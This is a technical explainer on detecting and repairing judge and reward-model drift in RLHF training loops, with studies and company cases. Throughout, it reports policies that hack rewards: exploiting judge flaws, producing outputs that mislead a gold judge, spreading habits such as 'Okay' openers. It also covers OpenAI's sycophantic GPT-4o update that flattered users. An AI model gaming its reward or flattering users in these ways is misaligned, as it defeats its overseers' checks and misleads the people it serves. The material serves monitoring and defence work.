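The verdict is "none" if neither monitor raises an alarm. It is "judge" if the anchor monitor raises an alarm alone, before the main monitor does, or within a set number of items after the main monitor does (the guard window). It is "system" if the main monitor raises an alarm and the guard window passes without one from the anchor monitor. In a preference loop, where the main monitor would test the agreement rate, "system" would point to the reward model.

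Suppose the baseline gap is 0.45, meaning the judge scores items 0.10 below the human labels on average. A stricter prompt then lowers its scores by another 0.12, and the gap falls to 0.39. The largest stake the method allows here is 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82. If every anchor had exactly this gap, each would multiply the wealth by 1 + 1.82 × 0.06 = 1.11, and the wealth would reach 100 after about 45 anchors, or 225 items in the main stream. Real gaps vary from item to item, which slows the growth.

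A change in the gap on the anchor set can only come from the judge, because the items, their human labels and the baseline stay fixed throughout the run and the policy's new outputs never enter the set. The main monitor scores current outputs, so its result can change when either the judge or the outputs change.

### Why the anchors have to react first

A judge that becomes stricter also gives current outputs lower scores, so the main monitor may raise an alarm as if the outputs had become worse. If the anchors show the change too late, the rule returns "system", and the team may retrain a reward model that had nothing wrong with it.

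Li demonstrated this by simulating a judge whose scores fell by 0.25. With 200 anchors and a re-scoring every five items, the anchors showed the drop after a median of 120 items, and the verdict was "judge" in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and a re-scoring every 20 items, the median was 420 items, and the verdict was "system" in 48 of the 60 runs. A more powerful main monitor therefore needs faster anchors or a longer guard window.

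Li then tested two real changes. In the first, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge and scored most criteria 0.02 to 0.07 higher. The anchors detected this in 60 of 60 runs, after a median of 498 items. The smaller set of anchors detected it in only 4 runs. No run produced a false alarm about the system, but Li's main monitor tests only for falling scores, so a more lenient judge couldn't have set it off.

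The second change was a stricter prompt for the same model, which is a better test of attribution because it lowers the scores. The rule returned "judge" in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300 items, and in 91 with a window of 50. In half of these runs the system had also become worse, and the rule is designed to return "judge" then too. A team that gets this verdict has to restore or re-baseline the judge and then test the reward model again, or it may miss a real fault.

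Both tests used the HelpSteer2 data. On a second dataset, which contains summaries, the anchors detected the version change in 50 of 60 runs. They led to the right verdict on the stricter prompt in all 120 runs (the abstract gives 240, but the results table has 120).

On the HelpSteer2 streams without drift, the e-processes raised false alarms in 3% of runs, compared with the 75% reported earlier for the rolling z-test. Li also tried a Page–Hinkley detector, which adds up deviations from the baseline and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. It raised few false alarms but caught the version change in only 8% of runs.

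*Who Drifted* is a single-author preprint. It simulates its streams from about 1,500 scored items per dataset, and none of the streams come from a policy in training.

The anchors also have limits. Li pools all topics, so a change that affects only code, for example, is harder to detect. The test tracks average gaps, so it would miss a judge that reorders the items but keeps the same averages. If the team's own standard changes, the old human labels need replacing.

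At the prices in the previous section, rescoring all 200 anchors costs about $0.31 with short verdicts, or $2.70 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A team that audits every 20 steps could afford to do this at each audit and compare each anchor's new score with its old one, which would also reveal changes in the anchors' order. Li didn't test this variant.

### How often judges agree with more trusted scores

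An unchanged judge still makes its original errors, and the anchor test can't detect them because they are part of the baseline. The judge can also become less accurate as the outputs it scores change, for the same reason that a frozen reward model can. To measure either problem, the team needs scores for current outputs from a source it trusts more than the judge.

Wang, Du and colleagues compared three judges with the gold reward in their rent-seeking experiments. On 444 pairs of answers, two Gemma 4 judges preferred the same answer as the gold reward 85.4% and 86.4% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with the gold reward on 87.0% of the pairs for which it chose a winner. The two reward models behind the gold reward agreed with each other on 91.4%, so some of the judges' disagreements with it probably involve pairs without a clear winner. All of these scorers are models, so none of the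 figures measure agreement with people.

A judge that rarely rejects anything can also have a high agreement rate. If 90% of answers are good, a judge that accepts every answer is right 90% of the time but provides no information. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the discrimination gap. This is the share of good answers that a judge accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts, so it is zero for a judge that accepts everything.

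### Correcting the judge with human labels

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 5,000 current outputs, and people check a random 300 of them. The figures are invented:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 71% | 10% |
| Judge rejects | 2% | 17% |

In this sample, the judge accepts 81% and people accept 73%, so the judge's rate is 8 points too high. The prediction-powered estimate from the previous section, now with people as the trusted scorer, subtracts this error from the judge's overall rate of 80%, which gives 72%. Its standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 using the human labels alone.

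Choi and colleagues use the older Rogan–Gladen correction. If s is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, α the share of bad outputs it accepts, and q its overall acceptance rate, then

share of good outputs = (q − α) / (s − α)

Here s is 71/73 = 97% and α is 10/27 = 37%, so the result is (0.80 − 0.37) / (0.97 − 0.37), or about 71%. When the denominator, called the discrimination gap, is small, slight errors in the measured rates cause large errors in the result.

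Using a judge can increase the number of human labels a team needs. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. On the text benchmark, only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and answering model needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers directly. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. On a benchmark with images, no pairing needed fewer labels. These results apply only to the Rogan–Gladen correction, not to the more precise prediction-powered estimate.

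A team can also have people check the outputs where human labels help most. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without assuming that the judge is accurate. Every output has some chance of a human check, and an inverse-probability correction accounts for the uneven selection. On Chatbot Arena data, this method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

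Those ranges remain valid however often the team looks at them. For a single planned check, 385 random labels are enough for a 95% interval of the same width, which is simpler and cheaper. The method behind those ranges assumes that the outputs keep coming from the same distribution, so in a preference loop it would suit studying one checkpoint better than a whole run.

A random sample may contain too few bad outputs to estimate α. If 5% of outputs are bad, a sample of 300 includes only about 15. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, faced this problem at Netflix, where judges check short texts that explain why a title was recommended. They used a benchmark of about 900 human-labelled texts, of which 54% were failures, a far higher share than the system normally produced. The benchmark therefore measures how well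 the judges recognise failures, but not how common failures are. People also rated about 300 new texts each week during the tests.

Kong and colleagues also compare the reasons for each rejection. An ordinary agreement rate counts a rejection as correct even if the judge's reason is wrong, but that judge may accept the next text with the same fault. A second language model makes the comparison, and its verdicts matched those of human raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs of reasons.

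### When the judge and the reward model are wrong together

The reward model and the judge agree more often when they make the same errors. Suppose the reward model picks the worse output in 20% of pairs and the judge in 15%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 3% of pairs and they agree on 71%. If they share most of their errors, so that both are wrong on 12%, they agree on 89%. The second audit looks much better even though the reward model is equally accurate in both cases.

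Gao, Hu and colleagues cite research showing that different language models often make highly correlated errors. A common remedy is to choose a judge from another model family. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on how much this helps, from experiments that combined policies and reward models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Relative to the gold reward, reward models scored outputs from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher than reward models from other families did.

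This premium existed before any optimisation, and training didn't give policies an extra advantage over reward models from their own family. After the same amount of RL, measured by KL divergence, the capture index differed by 0.002 between same-family and mixed pairings, with an interval from −0.100 to 0.101.

If LLM judges have a similar premium, it matters when a team compares policies from different families or applies a fixed pass mark. A judge from a family unrelated to any of the policies would avoid this. The premium mostly cancels when the judge compares two outputs or two checkpoints of the same policy, as most audits do.

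The result doesn't show that a judge from another family has different blind spots. Wang and colleagues' Qwen and Llama reward models both favored answers that adopt a user's wrong suggestion. They came from different families but, like every reward model in the experiment, had learned from the same preference data. The source of a judge's training data may therefore matter as much as its family, though this experiment can't separate the two effects because the data didn't vary.

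Human checks can find errors that both scorers make only if they include pairs on which the scorers agree, so a team that sends only disagreements to people would miss these errors. In the example with 89% agreement, both scorers are wrong on 12 of every 89 agreed pairs, so 100 randomly chosen agreed pairs would contain about 13 errors.

### What happens when policies train against a judge

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. A separate rule-based checker measured correctness and gave no reward. The researchers wanted to predict which of a judge's flaws the policy would exploit first, and they used a quantity they call exposure:

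exposure = outputs per step × share with the flaw × chance that the judge accepts them

With 256 outputs per step, a flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.1% of the policy's outputs has an exposure of 0.23 accepted outputs per step. A flaw that the judge accepts 40% of the time and that appears in 3% of outputs has an exposure of 3.1, so training reinforces it much sooner. In all 12 of the main runs in which the policy exploited the judge, it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs.

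A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it in training. On hard problems, policies exploited a 97.9%-accurate judge in all three runs, but a related 93.3%-accurate judge in only one of three. Lyu and colleagues had to add examples of the flaws to the policy's fine-tuning data because a policy this small almost never produced them on its own. The lesson is to test a judge on the kinds of bad output the current policy actually writes.

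Liu and colleagues trained policies against small judges and evaluated them with a larger gold judge. They also found that agreement on a fixed test didn't predict the result. Two of their four-billion-parameter judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, at 85.9 and 85.1 out of 100. Both had learned from the gold judge's scores, and the first had also learned from its written reasoning.

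Policies trained against either judge eventually earned very high rewards from it. With the second judge, the gold judge's scores stayed low, which showed that the policies were exploiting the judge they trained against. With the first, the gold judge's scores rose sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps, but at least one policy achieved this with outputs that misled the gold judge too. On a chart, that rise would look like a large improvement in quality. The gold judge still failed to detect these outputs after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times.

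A team should therefore keep at least one judge out of training, as Wang and colleagues did with their two Gemma 4 judges. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this judge also should not supply labels or reasoning to any scorer used in training. Even then, the judge can still be misled, as GPT-4.1, the outside judge, was by their policy. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the outputs, and all 100 that they inspected followed the same strategy.

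## What should be done once drift is confirmed?

If the anchors show no change in the judge, a fall in agreement points to a problem with the reward model. The team then has to confirm the fall on a fresh sample and find out which prompts or styles account for it. Next, it has to stop the run or return to an earlier checkpoint, repair the reward model, and test the repair on outputs that weren't used to make it.

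### Confirming the fall and finding its source

When a team singles out an audit because its result was low, chance probably contributed to that result. A second audit on new outputs from the same checkpoint avoids this selection bias. If each audit has a 5% risk of a false alarm, two independent audits both give one only 0.25% of the time. However, requiring both audits to show drift makes real drift easier to miss. With 528 pairs, one audit detects a fall from 80% to 75% four times out of five, but two such audits both detect it only 64% of the time. Doubling the second sample to about 1,060 pairs raises this to 78%. At 200 judge requests a minute, the second audit takes about 11 minutes, so the team can pause training while it waits.

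The team can then break down the fall in agreement by type of prompt. Suppose creative prompts make up half of the audit, and agreement fell by 24 points on them and by 6 on the rest. Creative prompts then account for 12 of the 15 points lost overall, and the team might remove them from the training loop until it has a better reward model for them.

Styles are harder to find because nobody knows in advance what to count. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a large language model (LLM) to look for them while training 35-billion-parameter policies on clinical counselling and creative writing. Every five training steps, the LLM read 32 rollouts, two from each of 16 prompts, with their scores and the sign of their advantages. It looked for habits that training was reinforcing, and a habit counted only if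 it appeared in answers to at least two prompts.

In the counselling run, the model found 20 habits. When the researchers trained a policy on the reward model alone, over 90% of its final replies showed at least one. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic". The habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces that named the forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

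Such a list only identifies habits that might explain the gap. The team still needs to run the editing test from the section on signals to measure how much of the gap each one explains.

### What an earlier checkpoint recovers

Baldo and colleagues tracked quality with an outside benchmark for each task. "Late average" covers steps 150 to 200:

| Task | Training reward | Best checkpoint | Late average |
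|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing | Reward model with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

For the policies trained on the reward model alone, going back to the best checkpoint would have recovered 0.30 points in counselling and 2.9 in writing. These figures are slightly too high, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. If the team saved that checkpoint, going back loses only the training done since then. But it doesn't fix the reward model, so training on from there with the same reward would probably lead to the same decline.

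### Retraining on the current policy's outputs

The direct repair is to collect new labels on what the policy now writes and retrain the reward model. Repeating this is called iterated RLHF. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the policy from the previous round wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better one. A new 70-million-parameter reward model then learned from these choices, starting from the same initial weights each round, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps.

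They varied what each round inherited from earlier ones, mostly with eight runs per setting:

| Inherited | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, an equal sample from each round, or all rounds together | All rounds together did best, mainly between 50 and 200 nats from the starting policy |
| Reward models | Latest only, average score, lowest score, or averaged weights | No combination clearly beat the latest model, but with 160 million parameters the average and lowest scores came close to pooling all the data |
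| Policy | The supervised starting policy, the last policy, or a blend of their weights | The supervised starting policy was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold score at those distances, however Wolf and colleagues combined the data. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every variant.

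Pooling all rounds gives the last reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so part of its advantage may come from having more data. But the reward model trained on only the latest round's 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, so fresh outputs help even when the amount of data stays the same.

Average scores made the repair look better than it was. Wolf and colleagues also put the proxy and gold rewards on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the two distributions drew closer at first, then separated as the policy moved further from its starting point. They separated fastest in the first round.

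Continuing from an overoptimized policy worked badly. When each round started from the previous round's policy, the average gold score didn't rise above zero in rounds three and four, even though the reward model had been trained on newer data. This happened because long training had narrowed the range of answers the policy produced. Blending the policy's weights with those of its starting point helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs. A team that has repaired its reward model should therefore restart from a checkpoint saved before the policy was overoptimized. Restarting from the supervised model is safest, but it discards all later progress.

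Baldo and colleagues tested retraining on a larger scale. They used rollouts from the counselling task to build about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply had none of the 20 habits and the rejected one had at least one, and added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs. The new reward model's accuracy on the usual test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% before. In a new run, the reward model's score again kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. Most of the habits the policy exploited were new. The preferred replies also had to score well with the old reward model, so the new pairs may have passed on some of its other errors.

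Some methods update the reward model without waiting for a failed audit. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a loop that updates it at every training step, using groups of answers from the current policy. The update is self-supervised, so it adds no new judgement from people or a stronger judge. It also makes monitoring harder, because a rise in the average score may come from changes in the policy or in the reward model.

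### Reweighting the labels the team already has

New labels cost time and money. Ackermann and colleagues' correction, which raised win rates in their summarisation task, uses only the old ones. By their loss argument, the ordinary fit is what statisticians call inconsistent: even unlimited old labels would leave an error on the current policy's answers, which then carries over into the policy's updates. The remedy is to multiply each labelled pair's loss by an importance weight. For a pair of answers A and C to one prompt,

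w = [π_now(A) / π_start(A)] × [π_now(C) / π_start(C)]

where π_now and π_start are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give to an answer. If A is now three times as likely as at the start and C half as likely, the pair counts 1.5 times. The labels themselves stay valid, because a person's choice between two given answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

These weights become extreme for long answers. If both answers in a pair have 50 tokens, and each token is 10% more likely than before, the pair's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. A few such pairs would dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues therefore cap each weight at 10 and then raise it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is then 1.0023, and an original weight of 1/14,000 becomes 0.99.

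The weights in the language experiments were thus close to uniform, so they probably didn't produce much of the gain. In a single-run comparison, moving the reference point of the KL penalty accounted for about two thirds of the gain. The comparison didn't include a reward model refitted with equal weights, so the source of the remaining four points is unclear. Stronger weighting, with powers up to 0.03, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend. The toy task, where the researchers used the full weights, is better evidence for the principle.

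An exact correction would require refitting the reward model after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues instead refit it at fixed intervals. A long interval of about 100,000 rollouts worked best, which was enough for the policy to stop improving against the current reward model. Each refit also resets a second network that predicts rewards, and that network is inaccurate for roughly the next 20,000 rollouts. RLOO and GRPO don't use such a network, so shorter intervals might suit them better.

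In one series, the win rate rose from 59.7% with ordinary training to 68.6% with two stages, 71.7% with three and 74.9% with five. Three stages took 653 minutes, 19% longer than ordinary training. Each new stage continued training the policy from where the last one ended, an approach that had failed in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. It probably worked here because ordinary training in this task had only levelled off by the first refit, and hadn't collapsed.

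The weighting method needs the starting policy's probability for every labelled answer. A team that generated its own data can compute these probabilities from a saved checkpoint, but preference data from other companies' models or from unknown sources usually comes without them. Weighting also can't help if no labelled answer contains the exploit, because there is no example to give more weight to.

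DIAL, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), doesn't need those probabilities. It combines labelled data from one domain with unlabelled text from another. One part of the network learns to tell the two domains apart, while the rest learns the labelled preferences and internal representations that make the domains hard to distinguish. With a two-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese, and from 84.5% to 92.0% with only ten labelled examples.

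In a preference loop, the current policy's outputs would be the unlabelled domain, a case Wu and Choudhury didn't test. An exploit is one difference between the current outputs and the old ones, so a reward model trained to ignore such differences might stop rewarding the exploit, or it might stop detecting the harm the exploit does.

### What cheaper responses give up

**A stronger KL penalty** requires changing only one setting and needs no labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly measured its effect on exploitation in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They altered a reward model to score headings, bold text and lists higher, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with three penalty strengths. Formatting initially increased at about the same rate with all three, but its final increase was 47% smaller with the strongest penalty than with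 one a quarter as strong. Standard theory predicts a 75% smaller increase. On this evidence, a stronger penalty limits how much the policy eventually exploits the reward model but doesn't delay the start of exploitation.

The penalty also limits useful changes because it depends only on distance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* likewise describes reduced exploration as a drawback. In Ackermann and colleagues' task, tuning the penalty improved ordinary training, but their full method still performed better. Gradient regularization is an alternative that penalises large gradients instead of distance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two penalties on school mathematics, with a small LLM judge supplying the reward. Both prevented the worst exploitation, and gradient regularization gave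 better final performance.

**Correcting one known bias** leaves the policy free to change in other ways. Baldo and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from a rollout's reward for each listed habit that an LLM judge found in it. This worked better than returning to the best checkpoint of the uncorrected run, as the earlier table shows. It requires a judge call for every rollout, about 100,000 in 200 steps, though one call covers the whole list. The correction also acts only after a habit has spread far enough for the model to detect it. For example, replies beginning with "Okay" became more common at the usual rate until a penalty explicitly covered them.

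Cruder corrections can backfire, as the length penalty and the two-model minimum did in Wang, Du and colleagues' audit experiments. Others may only slow the decline, as dropping random rubric criteria did. A correction makes most sense when one or two habits explain most of the gap. If the gap remains after the team accounts for those habits, retraining is worthwhile.

### Forecasting what a repair will do

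Test accuracy hardly changed in Baldo and colleagues' retraining, so it gave no warning that the new reward model was still exploitable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a more specific check before any new training. The team samples about 16 answers per prompt from the current policy and scores them with the old and new reward models on a common scale. For any behaviour, such as length,

expected change ∝ average over prompts of Cov(behaviour, new score − old score)

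Suppose four answers to a prompt have 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens, and the new model's scores differ from the old ones by +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The covariance is −25, so the new model should lead to shorter answers than the old one would. (With GRPO, the team first divides each model's scores by their standard deviation within the prompt.)

In tests with deliberately altered reward models, this forecasting method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes on which forecasts from all six starting policies agreed. It explained 82% of the size of the changes in formatting and length after 200 steps.

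A team can forecast quality by using a judge's score in place of the behaviour. For 200 prompts, the judge would have to score 3,200 answers, which would cost about $5 with short verdicts at the prices used earlier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues made this kind of forecast with a gold reward. When they replaced a reward model trained on 3,000 pairs with one trained on 20,000 or 80,000, the forecast correctly predicted that gold reward would rise, and it ranked the replacements correctly up to step 200. Length and formatting also rose, so a team that judged the repair by length alone would have rejected an improvement.

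The forecast was less reliable for the altered models. Its ranking of their effects on rent had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by step 200. The actual ranking had also reversed by then, so a 30-step trial run would have been just as misleading. The policy moved furthest from its starting point when the edit had reduced the reward for headings. The team should therefore keep auditing well beyond the first few dozen steps after a repair that removes the reward for a widespread habit.

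### Reusing audit verdicts as training labels

Audit verdicts make good training labels because they cover the current policy's outputs, including those the reward model gets wrong, and the team has already paid for them. But once the reward model has trained on a pair, its agreement with the judge on that pair no longer shows how well it scores new outputs. If agreement rises from 63% to 90% on the reused pairs but only to 70% on new ones, the repair has improved agreement by 7 points.

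To avoid this problem, the team permanently assigns every audit prompt to either training or testing before the run. It splits by prompt, not by pair, because answers to the same prompt share much of their content. The team may add verdicts from training prompts and targeted audits to the preference data, but never verdicts on test prompts. It chooses the test prompts at random so that the agreement rate on them stays comparable with the baseline.

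With 1,500 prompts and one pair for each, the team could train a new reward model on 1,000 pairs, as many as Wolf and colleagues labelled per round, and test both the old and new models on the other 500. Suppose the new model agrees with the judge on 70 pairs where the old one didn't, and disagrees on 35 where the old one agreed. Its agreement with the judge is then 35/500, or 7 percentage points, higher, with a standard error of 2.0 points. Holding back a third of the labels loses little of the gain from training if that gain grows with √(log M), as in Aouad and colleagues' formula, because 1,000 comparisons then give 97% of the gain from 1,500.

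The team can reuse the test prompts after the policy restarts, but not the old answers, because the new policy will write different ones. The team also shouldn't use one set of test verdicts to choose among many candidate repairs, because the best repair's score will be partly due to chance.

A reward model trained on the judge's verdicts also learns the judge's errors, even when the test prompts are kept out of training. Its agreement with the judge on those prompts can therefore rise without any gain in accuracy, so people have to label some of them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls for evaluating the finished system with held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts as well as the reward model's score.

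## What have companies disclosed about running such loops?

Researchers usually have to test a repaired reward model on benchmarks and held-out judgements, but a company can also test it by releasing the retrained policy to users. Meta, OpenAI, Cursor, DeepSeek and MiniMax have published accounts of what they reward in training, how they check it and what went wrong. None describes a fast reward model whose scores an LLM judge audits at set intervals. Meta's loop comes closest, and its account gives the most figures.

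### Meta's win-rate ceiling

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the team built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. The goal was engagement, which the team measured by breadth (how regularly the average user engages) and depth (the average amount of engagement among users who have any).

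In each cycle, annotators rank pairs of responses to recent conversations, and the team trains two reward models on the rankings. One scores a single response and supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. The other compares two responses and picks the better one, and the team uses it only to evaluate new versions. Both models train on the same labels, so any mistakes in the labels affect both.

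LLM judges then check responses to a separate set of prompts for faults such as a preachy tone, needless refusals and breaches of a character's instructions. Simple rules count length, lists and emojis. The results guide the next round of annotation but aren't used in the reward, so these checks are a kind of monitoring audit. However, they measure how common each fault is, not how often the reward model misranks a pair.

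The last check is a seven-day experiment with real users. The new version and the current one typically each get 10% of traffic. Seven of the eight versions after launch increased engagement. Version 11, for example, raised engagement breadth by 4.5% and engagement depth by 18.2%.

Version 12 failed in the user experiment, where breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model had preferred its responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal traffic, it had preferred them only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy toward responses on which the reward model was unreliable.

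The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and keeps the reward model's win rate below 65%, ideally at 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits and engagement rose again, which Nie and colleagues take as validation. This is weak evidence for the exact 65% limit, because the team chose it after a single failure and changed its annotation guidelines and data at the same time.

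The ceiling treats a very large improvement in one update as implausible. It is easy to apply because it needs only the reward model's own scores, but it wouldn't catch a slower failure, in which each version beats the last in a believable 60% of comparisons while real quality stays flat. The reward model had also overestimated improvements from early on. Before launch, people preferred each new version to its predecessor in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model scored the new version higher in 53.6% to 57.6%.

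The emoji count would have been a poor warning sign, because emoji use jumped in both version 11 and version 12, and version 11 was one of the most successful releases.

In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, yet the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the conversations in the training prompts, whose style the policy copies, and they now clean the prompts as well. A reward for cheerful wording that tends to come with emojis could have had the same effect, so the cause of a spreading habit can be hard to trace.

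### How fast Meta's reward models went out of date

Meta's report also contains an unusually direct measurement of ageing. The team retrained its reward model as new batches of preference data arrived, each time on all the data so far, and then tested every reward model on every batch. The table gives accuracy on pairs that annotators judged from saved conversations:

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
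|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost 15 points on a batch that closed only 25 days later. On pairs from live chats between annotators and the characters, it fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing. Accuracy recovered each time the team added the new batch, so the new pairs weren't simply too noisy to learn from. (This assumes that the test pairs were not also training pairs, which would exaggerate both the fall and the recovery.)

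These figures don't show what caused the drift. Between batches, Meta's policy model changed, and its users and their prompts may have changed too. The team kept the annotation guidelines nearly constant, so a change in the intended standard is a less likely cause.

The data cut-offs are 25, 31 and 41 days apart, so Meta was refreshing its reward model roughly monthly. The accuracy loss between neighbouring batches suggests that monthly refreshes were not too frequent. Nie and colleagues trace the idea of improving a chat model through repeated deployment to earlier research from 2020.

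Like fresh labels, fresh prompts helped. The team trained the same checkpoint twice, once on prompts from the latest version's traffic and once on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In a user experiment, the policy trained on the recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other.

Another Meta experiment compared two ways of choosing the labels used to check a reward model. Three annotators judged each pair. Measured against one randomly chosen label per pair, the accuracy of reward models that score single responses was 59.0% before training and 58.9% to 60.2% after. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Training had helped, but single labels were too noisy to show the improvement. A team that checks a repair against one label per pair could therefore reject a better reward model. However, unanimous pairs are easier,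 so accuracy on them overstates accuracy on ordinary traffic.

### User approval as both reward and test

Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These models took little compute to run, but they had biases that a policy could exploit. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, and rarely gave one for a clarifying question. Meta therefore uses their predictions only as extra scores when it selects example responses for fine-tuning, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

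OpenAI had put a similar signal into the reward. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed three days later.

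The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no weights or comparisons, so how much the thumbs ratings contributed is unknown. The failure also differs from the drift of a frozen reward model, because OpenAI had changed the reward itself.

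Before release, the update went through four kinds of check:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, but none tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users |
| Small experiment with users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said that the behaviour felt slightly off |

OpenAI weighed the positive numbers against the testers' doubts and released the update. The user experiment was a much weaker check than it looked, because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the policy had just been trained partly on thumbs ratings. If flattery earns approval in training, it will probably earn approval in the experiment too. The same problem arises when a team trains a policy on a judge's verdicts and then uses that judge to measure progress. Only the testers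 raised doubts, and they had no formal power to stop the launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the fault clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) that night, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted four or five days, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

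OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when user experiments look good and the evidence of a problem is qualitative. It also planned an optional early test phase for some releases. It didn't announce a numerical threshold for any of these, so someone still has to judge how serious a concern is.

### A habit that outlasted its reward

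A later OpenAI case did less harm but took much longer to resolve. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures unusually often. OpenAI traced this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal favoured metaphors about such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* cites OpenAI figures showing that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions.

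By those figures, a Nerdy response contained on average about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. A random audit of 528 outputs would have included only about 13 Nerdy ones, so checking each personality separately would have been a better way to find the source than looking at an overall average.

OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* that it retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. The reward had shaped outputs, and a feedback loop in training had spread the habit to other modes. Correcting a reward therefore isn't enough if its effects have already entered the next model's training data.

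### New checkpoints every few hours

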